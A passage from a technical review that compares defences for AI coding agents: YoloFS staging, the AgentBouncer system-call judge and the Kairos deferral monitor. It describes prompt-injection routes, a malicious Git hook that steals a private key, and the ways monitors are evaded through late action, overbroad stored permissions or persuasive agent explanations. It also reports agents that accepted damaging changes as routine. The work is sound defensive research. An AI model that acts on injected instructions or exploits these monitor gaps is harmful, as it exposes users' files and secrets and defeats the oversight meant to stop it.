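With only 8 successes in 11, however, the true rate for commands of this kind could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. All 11 commands were harmful, so the test didn't measure how often an agent would undo changes that the user wanted. Undoing also depends on the agent's cooperation, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may well leave the damage in place. In that case, only the staging and the user's review protect the files.

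### Damage that looks like part of the job

In three projects the agent accepted the damage. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deploying. An installation script overwrote two settings files, including the `.env` file, with standard production values, and the agent judged the new contents safe. A program meant to fix the settings reset them instead, and the agent read both files and mistook the changes for the expected fixes.

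The agent had an accurate list of the changed files in all three cases, so better information about effects would not have helped. It did not know what the user wanted, and the damaging changes seemed plausible given the task's name, so only the user could have corrected the mistake.

No user took part in the experiment, yet YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* scores YoloFS 11 out of 11 for catching the damage. The real files were unharmed in every run because nobody committed the changes, but in three runs the outcome would have depended on someone noticing the problem. Codex scores 0 out of 11, although it also left the decision to the user each time. The researchers treat the two differently because a Codex prompt contains only the command, whereas a YoloFS review lists the files. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that a user would have made the right decision.

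Alice would probably notice that her whole source folder had disappeared. The overwritten `.env` file is harder to check, since she would have to compare the old and new values and know which were right. Review is also harder in larger projects. When Zhong and colleagues measured the system's speed on a session of Linux kernel development, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. Nobody can read a list that long, so a reviewer would have to filter out the generated files and trust that nothing important was among them.

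Some evidence suggests that people take a review more seriously than a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission. However, a plan is not a list of changes, and people may reject one because they prefer another approach. In a survey of 115 software practitioners who use agents, 73.9% said that they manually review an agent's changes, and 52.3% that they check the result once the agent has finished (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). These answers are self-reported, and real reviews are probably less thorough.

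Relying on the user's review seems reasonable when changes are few and easy to recognise as wrong. But the user may well miss the kind of damage that the agent accepted, and for the same reason, especially when the user is in a hurry and the agent's summary describes the changes as expected.

### Prompts on routine tasks

The other experiment measured how often each agent interrupts its user. Zhong and colleagues set 112 tasks. Each was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting, on a path inside the project, outside it, or reached through a link. A program answered the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could.

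| Agent | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Inside the project | Outside | Through a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts from Claude Code without reducing the share of completed tasks. These tasks included deletions and overwrites that the user had asked for, so the result also suggests that the agent doesn't often undo legitimate work, at least when the request is this simple.

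Nearly all of the reduction in prompts came from inside the project, where the rules allowed everything. Outside the project, asking about paths produced 0.9 prompts per task and asking about commands produced 1.1. Codex had as few prompts as YoloFS because its sandbox also permits writing in the project, but it does not stage those writes.

The main advantage of path prompts should appear over a longer session. The rules that Codex suggested for commands were sometimes so specific that they would never apply again, whereas a rule about a folder covers every later access there. Tasks with a single operation don't measure how many prompts this saves, or how many would come up in a realistic job, such as installing software that keeps its settings and caches in several places.

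The comparison is also dated, since it used Claude Code 2.1.45 and Codex 0.101.0, from early 2026. In August, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check for new sessions on several of its plans, so the figure of 0.9 prompts per task no longer applies to those users.

### Do path prompts escape approval fatigue?

A program approved every request in the experiment, so the results show how many prompts appeared but not how well people would answer them. Studies suggest that people often answer such prompts poorly, and fatigue is only part of the reason.

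Anthropic reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text usually contained enough information to recognize the danger. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify relying less on prompts, and the testers were not risking their own files. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a system that removed fatigue would raise the refusal rate only from about 5% to 17%.

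Better information seems to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 people make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each group used a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
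| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last improvement is uncertain because the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the violations.

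A YoloFS prompt contains a path, an operation and a process name, so it is closest to the second row. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent asks to send `report.csv` to an approved auditor. Several steps earlier, the agent had copied raw invoice data into that file, which the user wanted to keep private. A YoloFS prompt to read `report.csv` would give the user no sign of the invoice data beyond the file's name. The SSH key is an easier case because the user can tell from the path alone that the file is sensitive. Nobody has yet tested how well people judge prompts of this kind.

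People may also be careful about the wrong operations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 98.1% said they are more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense in most current systems, where a bad write does lasting damage. YoloFS makes writes reversible, so reads deserve the most attention there. Prompts that name a file may still help somewhat, since 31.8% said they check the file named in a request and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

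In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action, while another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or reading private information.

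The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They received an average of 10.9 prompts each instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have wanted the travel insurance they hadn't requested. But they also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. The 66.8% and 40.3% aren't strictly comparable, because people with rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask". Still, the result is a warning for YoloFS, which makes "ask" the default for the home directory.

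Under the model of fatigue that *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, and approval protects only against the effects it covers. In the experiment, YoloFS's rules allowed all reading inside the project. Unless the user adds a rule for the `.env` file, the agent can read the passwords in it without asking.

Remembered answers have a similar weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. With commands, they can widen it a great deal. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have a rule that permits something like any Python program. A YoloFS rule is clearly better because it can't reach beyond its folder. But a user tired of questions about a settings folder can allow the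 whole home directory with one answer, and the rule will still be there in the next session.

Path prompts therefore reduce approval fatigue but do not eliminate it. They are most likely to work if they are rare and concern files whose names make the risk obvious, such as keys. They also need someone to answer them. If Alice leaves the agent to work overnight, YoloFS will deny every access that her rules do not cover, and a task that needs one of those files will fail.

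## Can a language model decide each access before it runs?

If Alice leaves her agent working overnight, a second language model could answer the permission prompts that YoloFS would have shown her. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, does this for agents that write software. It intercepts system calls through seccomp, a Linux feature, rather than through a file system, so its tests are evidence about the model's decisions but not about FUSE. An overlay could still hold a request while the same model decides whether to allow it.

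### How a request reaches AgentBouncer

With seccomp, the kernel runs a small filter on every system call that a program and its descendants make. The filter can allow the call, refuse it, or pass it to another program for a decision. In the last case, according to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel blocks the caller and does not execute the call until the other program replies. The reply either allows the call or returns an error. This resembles the FUSE exchange, but AgentBouncer also receives requests to start programs, stop processes and connect to the network.

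AgentBouncer reduces a file request to the operation, the path, and whether it reads or writes. At the start of each tool call, the harness provides context by sending AgentBouncer the call and the accompanying explanation from the agent's model. An overlay would also need context from the harness, because a FUSE request contains neither the user's task nor the tool call.

The manual page warns that this mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", because the details of a request can change between the check and the execution. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* also says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Joos and Pradel don't discuss the warning. They write that allowed calls "proceed as usual", which suggests that the kernel executes the caller's own request, and none of their attacks seems to involve changing a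 request after the check. An overlay should be less vulnerable to such changes, because the FUSE program works from the kernel's copy of the request and carries out the operation itself.

### Four steps to a decision

A single task produces an average of 28,167 requests, far too many to send to a language model. AgentBouncer therefore tries three quicker steps first:

1. If the model has already decided the same request during this run, AgentBouncer repeats that decision.
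2. If the request matches a record in a preset profile, AgentBouncer follows the record.
3. If the model has earlier extended a permission to a whole folder that contains the file, AgentBouncer allows the request.
4. Otherwise, AgentBouncer asks the model, which answers "allow" or "deny" with a one-sentence reason.

The profile settles 96.69% of requests, and the two kinds of stored decision settle another 3.28%. The model, called the judge below, receives about eight requests per task.

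In the tests, the profile contained only the 60 general permissions, which cover what almost any task needs. Users can add bans, which override permissions. The judge can't lift a ban, because it only receives requests that no record covers. Like Hempel and colleagues, Joos and Pradel left bans out of their tests to avoid fitting the defence to the attacks.

The third step exists because programs often access many files in the same folder. When a test run writes its first temporary file, the judge can allow the write and extend the permission to the whole temporary folder. Under its instructions, the judge may do this only if everything in the folder is equally safe, and never for a folder that also holds passwords or keys.

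### Necessity and safety

The judge considers whether the access is necessary for the user's task and the current tool call, and whether it is safe. It then combines the two answers:

- It denies an unsafe access, however necessary it seems.
- It allows a safe access that is clearly necessary.
- In between, the less clear the need, the more certain the judge has to be that the access is safe.

Allowing only necessary accesses would interfere with ordinary programming, because an agent often explores before it knows what it needs. For example, it may write a small script in the temporary folder to try out an idea. The task may turn out not to need the script, but writing it does no harm, so the judge allows it.

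The judge's instructions are a little looser than the first rule. The judge must deny access to private keys and password files "unless the task explicitly requires them". An agent that has to log in to a server needs that exception, but it makes the judge's decision depend heavily on the wording of the task, part of which an attacker may have written.

### One refused deletion

In one of the tests, the agent used the `validate_patch` tool that also deletes the system file `/etc/gshadow`. The deletion went as follows:

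1. The agent calls the tool to check its finished patch, and the harness notifies AgentBouncer.
2. The tool opens `/dev/null`, where programs discard output, and the profile allows this.
3. The tool asks the kernel to delete `/etc/gshadow`. The kernel holds the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which finds no stored decision or record for it.
4. The judge receives the task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the request. It decides that the deletion is harmful and has nothing to do with checking a patch.
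5. The kernel returns a permission error to the tool, and the file stays where it is.
6. When the tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a note about the refusal to the output, and the agent goes on to complete its task.

Joos and Pradel relate this design to Anderson's reference monitor because it checks each operation before it runs. Anderson also required a monitor to be small enough to analyse, which the judge is not, and Joos and Pradel say that AgentBouncer offers no formal guarantees. But the judge is outside the agent, so it can block an operation without the agent's cooperation.

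### The test

The attacks came from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of risky code. Joos and Pradel took 17 categories, such as changing sensitive files or sending data to an attacker, with five variations of each. That made 85 goals, and each goal reached the agent by four routes:

- an instruction added to the task description (prompt injection)
- a tool that does more than its description says
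- a malicious script already on the machine, plus an instruction to run it
- a project whose own code carries out the attack when the agent runs the tests or imports the project.

This gave 340 attacks. Each accompanied a programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past GitHub issues with hidden tests for the solution. The agent ran shell commands freely, and GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and judge. An attack counted as successful if its effect appeared on the machine or at the attacker's server.

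| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Harmless calls that failed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| Llama Guard, on the prompt | The opening prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
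| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard, on tool calls | Each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they run | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Only Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, came close to AgentBouncer's security, and it did so by blocking most of the agent's attempted actions. Drift allowed every attack by the last three routes because the text of the tool calls showed no sign of them.

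The small differences in completed tasks mean little. Llama Guard blocked none of the harmless prompts, so the agent it guarded was in effect unsupervised, but that agent completed 75.29% of the 85 tasks and the agent with no defence completed 71.47%. The 72.94% completed with AgentBouncer is well within that variation. AgentBouncer seems to reduce task completion little, if at all, though it does make the agent slower and more expensive to run.

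Joos and Pradel had to adapt some of the rival defences, for example by rewriting AgentSpec's rules for a shell, and those defences might have performed better if adapted differently. AgentBouncer's own result held up with a different model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash served as both agent and judge, 7.65% of the attacks succeeded.

### Refusing an operation or killing the program

AgentSentinel is the closest competing system, because it also gives a language model the task and the system events. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentSentinel* that it halts execution until an audit is complete, but in their design a probe first logs an event, and the monitor then suspends the process that caused it. After the audit, the monitor resumes the process or kills it. Deleting a file takes a single system call, so the file can be gone before the monitor suspends the process. This happened with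 `/etc/gshadow`, which was already gone by the time AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion as harmful and killed the tool.

In the tests by Joos and Pradel, 24 attacks achieved their full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and 37 more had a partial effect before it stopped them. An attacker could exploit this delay by using steps that each finish before the monitor reacts.

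But lateness explains only 24 of AgentSentinel's 115 failures. If it had stopped those attacks in time, 27% of all attacks would still have succeeded, more than twice AgentBouncer's share. Much of the remaining gap comes from the information each judge received. AgentSentinel's judge received the address of a network connection but not the full URL or the contents, and it passed 32 of 100 network attacks as safe. AgentBouncer routes traffic through a proxy that reveals both, and its judge passed 2. AgentSentinel's judge also never reviewed some kinds of harmful action. For example, stopping an unrelated background program triggered no audit, and 16 of the 20 attacks that tried to stop a program succeeded.

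Hu and colleagues reported better results from their own benchmark of 60 attack scenarios, where AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of cases on average. They counted a case as a success if the monitor refused the harmful operations, whereas Joos and Pradel checked whether the harm had occurred. The two studies also used different models. The benchmark still provides good evidence for monitoring system events, because the success rate fell to 29.2% when Hu and colleagues removed the event tracing and left the model with only the tool calls.

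Refusing a single operation also reduces the harm from the judge's mistakes. In runs without attacks, AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, compared with an error rate of 2.48% for AgentSentinel. Every AgentSentinel mistake made a call fail because it killed the process, but most programs continued after AgentBouncer's refusals, and only 0.25% of harmless calls failed. In runs with attacks, nearly four-fifths of the wrongly affected calls involved `/etc/passwd`, a file that commands such as `ls` read to turn user numbers into names. If they can't read it, they display the numbers.

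### The attacks that succeeded

All 36 successful attacks were in six of the 17 categories, where they made up 30% of the 120 attacks. No attack in the other 11 categories succeeded by any route. The overall success rate of about one in ten therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The judge is very good at refusing plainly destructive operations, but much less reliable when a request could be innocent.

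Most of the 36 were of the second kind. In many of them, an agent read a possibly sensitive file and did nothing further with it. Whether that is an attack is debatable, but a read can't be undone.

Controlling the network as well as file access helped AgentBouncer stop one attempted data theft. The malicious code tried to read a security configuration file and send it to an outside server. The judge allowed the read in three of the four routes, since reading a configuration file is harmless by itself, but it blocked the transfer in all four. An overlay with the same judge but no network control would have stopped this attack in only one of the four routes.

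More information about each access, such as the text of a write, would probably help the judge more than stricter instructions. Anthropic had some success with a similar change to the automated check in Claude Code, which is also a language model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked this check by inserting harmful actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the model more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

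Some harm may not be recognisable even then. For example, an agent can write code that does damage only when another system runs it after the session. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that such a step may not look unsafe when it happens.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

The judge decides each request in the context of one tool call, but AgentBouncer stores the decision without that context. If the judge lets a test program write to a file, any later tool in the same run can write to that file too. This is the reuse of old approvals that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Refusals also persist, so an agent that is refused a file still can't access it if a legitimate need arises later in the task.

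Folder permissions carry more risk because they cover files that the judge has not evaluated. In one run, a harmless search read a file about the computer's processors, and the judge extended the permission to all of `/sys`, a large tree of kernel settings. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without any check. The leak was trivial because the setting held only the size of a memory area, but the permission was far broader than the search required.

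Stored decisions caused only 2 of the 36 successes, so this is a small weakness so far, but the attacks weren't designed to exploit it. AgentBouncer also limits the damage by discarding all stored decisions at the end of a run. AgentSentinel can keep some for longer, because its judge labels a file operation as safe for the next occurrence, the current task or all tasks. Hu and colleagues tried to exploit this with two consecutive tasks, the second of which relied on approvals from the first. The attempt worked with one of the four models they tested, because that model's summary of the second task still included the first.

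### Whose account of the task?

The agent's explanation of its tool call helps the judge, which often can't tell from the command alone why the agent is running it. The explanation can also mislead the judge, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions will explain its actions in the attacker's terms. Joos and Pradel withhold tool output from the judge but include the agent's explanation.

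Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite choice. The model that checks Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but nothing else the agent wrote and no tool output. Anthropic says this is meant to stop the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool output, the checker did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

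That is a good reason to doubt that AgentBouncer's judge should rely on the explanation, but it isn't proof, because Anthropic's checker judges whole commands, while AgentBouncer's judges single operations, which may be harder to interpret without an explanation. Joos and Pradel don't report testing the judge without one.

Removing it would not solve the whole problem, because two of the four routes put the attacker's text in the task description, which the judge treats as the user's wishes. These routes succeeded in 14.12% of cases, compared with 7.06% for the other two. The judge did resist the clearest abuses. For example, when a planted script presented as a compulsory check tried to overwrite the user's cloud passwords, the judge refused because no such check would need to do that. The attacker's text was written to persuade the agent, however. An attacker who wrote for the judge might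 do better, especially when the agent and judge are the same model and may be misled by the same argument.

A judge that sees only genuine messages from the user can still misread them. Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real actions that had gone too far, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to a project, and the checker treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

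A stricter checker would miss fewer harmful actions but block more harmless ones. Claude Code's quick first pass missed only 6.6% of these harmful actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second pass reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through. AgentBouncer may be able to be stricter, because programs recover from most of its mistaken refusals.

After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code also stops the agent and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the process. AgentBouncer's judge can only allow or deny, so it must decide even when it lacks information the user could supply.

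## Can a write be held until its consequences are visible?

AgentBouncer's judge has to allow or deny each operation before it runs, so it can't use anything that happens afterwards. Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built around a virtual machine, can also defer the decision. A deferred write goes into the overlay's upper layer, where the agent can use the new file while the real folder stays unchanged. Kairos decides later, when the agent's next steps may have revealed what the write does.

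### A hook from a stranger's guide

Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with a Git hook, a program that Git runs automatically at a certain point. According to Git's manual, a pre-commit hook runs when someone calls `git commit` to record changes, and it can stop the commit. The default one catches lines that end in stray spaces.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to set up a repository, and the agent follows an online guide written by Eve, an attacker:

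1. The guide tells the agent to install a pre-commit hook, and the agent writes the file.
2. Kairos can't trace the hook to a trusted source, but no rule forbids it either. Kairos stages the file and defers the decision.
3. The agent carries on and runs `git commit`. Git finds the staged hook and runs it.
4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside server. The policy forbids this, so Kairos refuses the request.
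5. The judge, which decides deferred operations, receives the attempted theft as evidence and discards the hook. The real repository never contained it.

If a monitor had to decide at step 1, refusing such writes would break legitimate setups, and allowing this one would leave Eve's hook in the repository even if the monitor later blocked the theft.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem formally. Let π_M(H) be the part of a history H that a monitor M can observe. If π_M(H) = π_M(H′) and only H contains a violation, M can't reliably decide whether to let the operation take effect. Waiting makes both histories longer, and M may then be able to observe a difference between them.

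Step 4 assumes an explicit rule about the key. Without one, Kairos would have deferred the request, as it does for any server that the policy doesn't name, and the judge would have had nearly the same evidence.

The evidence appears only if the hook does something suspicious while the write is on hold, and Kairos has to settle every held write by the end of the task. If the agent never runs `git commit`, or the hook does nothing suspicious before then, the judge has little more evidence than it would have had at step 1. Deferral therefore doesn't protect against code that does its damage after the session.

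### Which operations can wait

Kairos makes these decisions about effects, which are outgoing operations that would become observable outside the virtual machine. Its treatment of an operation depends on whether the agent needs a real result to continue:

| Operation | What Kairos can do | What the agent has in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Write or delete a project file | Hold the change in the upper layer | The changed files |
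| Send a request that changes something on a server | Hold the request at the network proxy | A stand-in response |
| Send a request that fetches something | Decide before sending it | Nothing until the decision |
| Read a project file | Let it through and record the contents | The real contents |

The prototype sorts network requests by type, assuming that the agent needs the response to a GET request, the usual way to fetch a page, but not the response to a request that changes something. This division is rough. An agent that creates an entry in an issue tracker, for example, may need the entry's number for its next step, and a stand-in response can't supply the right number.

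Kairos never holds or refuses a file read under this scheme, because a read brings data in and the decision rule covers only what goes out. Fetching a web page counts as outgoing because the request leaves the machine and could carry a secret in its address. Keeping a project file secret therefore depends on the checks on later requests and on the company that runs the model, which receives what the agent reads. To stop the agent from ever reading a file, a user has to keep it out of the shared folder or use a monitor that can refuse reads, such as YoloFS.

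### Working ahead of the decision

The agent's next steps may depend on a held write, so Kairos also holds the effects that follow, in a group called a speculative scope. If the judge approves, Kairos copies the staged changes into the working directory and sends the held requests. Otherwise it discards both. In the hook example, the agent ran `git commit` inside the same scope, so a rejection would presumably discard the commit too, and the agent would have to repeat it.

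The method is older than AI agents. Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, used it to speed up access to files stored on a network. Their modified Linux kernel predicted the server's reply, saved a copy of the program's state, and let the program continue without waiting. The kernel kept the program's output from the screen and the network until the prediction proved correct. If the prediction was wrong, the kernel ended the program and restarted it from the saved copy, so to the user "it appears that the speculative execution never happened".

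Kairos can't restart an agent this way. Its proxy logs the messages between the harness and the model, but Kairos can't return that conversation to an earlier state because it works with unmodified agents. After a refusal, the conversation may still contain a stand-in response to a request that Kairos never sent. Kairos therefore sends the agent a list of the withheld effects, with instructions to continue with the rest of the task and to retry a withheld effect only if the task explicitly requires it. Whether the agent's later work is consistent with what really happened then depends on the model.

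Several other systems from 2026 delay effects at the tool interface. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, makes local changes to a copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is ordinary, but together they could leak the key. In their tests on 45 workflows of this kind, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. *Atomix* (2026) also holds back irreversible actions, because restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo an email or a booking.

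*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the idea to databases. Its system runs an approved command in a private transaction and compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent. In the paper's example, the command ran successfully, but its two changes did not match the approval, so the system undid both.

Kairos differs mainly in holding effects at the virtual machine's boundary, so it also covers scripts the agent writes and runs.

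### Labels for trust and sensitivity

Kairos gives data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is a level between "public" and "critical". When an operation combines values, the result takes the more restrictive label, so a trusted value combined with an untrusted one is untrusted.

The operator, who will often be the user, writes a short policy file that sets the starting labels. The file lists the trusted sources and the sensitive locations, and gives each outside party a clearance, the highest level of data it may receive. The operator also declares whether the user's request counts as trusted. Everything else starts as untrusted and public.

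As the agent works, Kairos keeps a set T of values that arrived from trusted sources and a set S of sensitive values. Only incoming data can add to these sets, because otherwise an agent under Eve's influence could make an address trusted by writing it down. A file the agent writes takes on the combined labels of everything the agent had read by then, so the agent can't remove a label by passing data through a file.

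### Three questions and a rule

The policy answers three questions about each effect, in this order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid it? An operator might forbid deleting a repository's history, for example.
2. Do the values that steer it come from a trusted source? These include a request's destination, an email's recipient, or a command to run. The rest of the content may be untrusted, since a summary of an email has to contain some of the email's text.
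3. Is the data in it cleared for its destination?

If no rule forbids the effect and the answers to the last two questions are yes, the policy vouches for it. With eᵢ for the effect and σᵢ₋₁ for everything that crossed the boundary before it, the decision δ is:

δ(σᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) = REFUSE if a rule forbids eᵢ; RELEASE if the policy vouches for eᵢ; DEFER otherwise

The condition for vouching is:

(∀x ∈ G(eᵢ): D(x, Tᵢ₋₁)) ∧ ℓ(eᵢ) ⊑ clr(obj(eᵢ))

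G(eᵢ) is the set of steering values, and D(x, Tᵢ₋₁) means that x matches a value the agent has already received from a trusted source. On the right, ℓ(eᵢ) is the highest sensitivity of any data in the effect, obj(eᵢ) is its target, and clr is the target's clearance. ⊑ means "no higher than". Kairos would release a request that carries only public data to an address in Alice's task, but would defer the same request if the address came from an email.

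Files in the working directory have the highest clearance because data written there stays inside the boundary. A file write therefore always passes the third question, so the policy must catch Eve's hook with the second. This works if the policy treats the hook's text as a command. But ordinary source files also contain text that will eventually run, and Hempel and colleagues give no general method for finding the steering values in a file's bytes. How often Kairos would defer normal programming work seems to depend heavily on which text the policy treats as a command.

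### What the judge may decide

Hempel and colleagues call the judge a decision oracle. It can be a language model, a person or another rule engine, and it returns "release" or "refuse" for each deferred effect. The judge can't override a refusal by the policy.

In the experiments, the judge was a separate language model without tools. It received the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the events that led to them, and the relevant outside text, marked as data. It also received a plain statement of where each value came from, for example that an account number came from a bill and not from the user's message. Hempel and colleagues avoided the word "untrusted" in these statements because a model tends to read it as a verdict. If the judge failed to answer or gave an answer that made no sense, Kairos refused the effect.

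The outside text is useful evidence, but an attacker can also use it to influence the judge. Hempel and colleagues assume the judge is honest, but not that it is always right.

Nobody has tested Kairos with a person as the judge. The person would see more than a path and an operation, which may help, because participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved fewer violations when their prompts contained more context. Deferral would also give the person time to decide. But if Alice were asleep, her agent could continue only until something forced a decision, such as a second doubtful write.

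### The benchmarks had no file system

The attack tests did not use the overlay. In AgentDojo and its two extensions, an adapter passed simulated tool calls to Kairos in place of real file operations and network requests. The policy, labels, speculative scopes and judge ran as they would in the full system.

The attack figures therefore measure the policy and the judge, not the file system. They may also overstate how well the policy works, because it had more information about each simulated action than it would have about a real file operation.

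Hempel and colleagues also say that no existing benchmark builds an attack from individually legitimate steps. The hook is such an attack, so the case that best justifies deferral remains untested.

### Results against rival defences

The table gives the attack success rate, then benign utility, in percent. Each benchmark used a different model as the agent.

| Defence | AgentDojo (GPT-4.1) | AgentDyn (GPT-4o) | AutoDojo (GPT-4o-mini) |
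|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 82.7 | 37.8 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 66.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.3 | 36.3 / 59.6 |
| Spotlighting | 49.2 / 81.7 | 27.6 / 55.0 | 46.8 / 59.6 |
| Injection detector | 9.5 / 40.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 47.4 |
| Progent | 11.5 / 78.2 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 |
| Drift | – | 0.8 / 30.0 | 6.4 / 49.1 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 / 38.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 26.3 |
| Kairos | 2.7 / 85.1 | 1.7 / 51.7 | 8.8 / 65.3 |

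Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after outside text, and Spotlighting marks that text as data. A detector removes text that looks like an injected instruction. Progent uses a language model to write rules for tool calls based on the task, and updates them as the agent works. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before reading any outside text, then restricts where each value may go.

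On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% without a measurable loss of benign utility. CaMeL stopped more attacks but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Attacks got past Kairos in only two of the four simulated settings, travel (11 of 140) and Slack (3 of 105). With two open-weight models as the agent, the rate fell from 28.3% to 1.3% for one and from 32.3% to 2.4% for the other.

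*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the repository example. It points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. A defence can do well on the others by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring all outside instructions. AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require replanning and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them, because its program was already fixed. Progent blocked more and more of the tools that the agent needed. Kairos completed 51.7%, close to the 53.3% for an undefended agent.

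This is the best evidence for Kairos's approach, since an agent setting up software constantly has to follow strangers' instructions. The comparison isn't exact, however, because Hempel and colleagues ran only Kairos on AgentDyn and AutoDojo and took the figures for the other defences from the papers that introduced those benchmarks.

Hempel and colleagues rank defences by a single score, benign utility multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Kairos ranks first on all three benchmarks. Prompt sandwiching ranks second on AgentDyn, with 43.6, although nearly a third of attacks succeed against it. Their comparison omits Drift, which would score about 30, with fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding. A user with valuable secrets would probably prefer Drift to sandwiching, so the separate figures for utility and failed attacks are more informative than the combined score.

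None of these tests measures the value of waiting by itself. Hempel and colleagues' strict test, described earlier, removed both deferral and the judge, and it halved benign utility. They report no version in which the judge decides every doubtful effect immediately. Some of the recovered utility, perhaps most of it, may come from having a judge, since AgentBouncer's results show that a judge can preserve utility without waiting.

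The judge doesn't seem to need to be the strongest model. Hempel and colleagues tested nine pairings of agent and judge from one model family on the banking tasks, and at most 2.1% of attacks succeeded with any pairing. With the smallest judge, two of the three agents each completed 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks than with the middle-sized one, but that is a difference of only two out of 16 tasks in a single run.

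### An attacker who adapts

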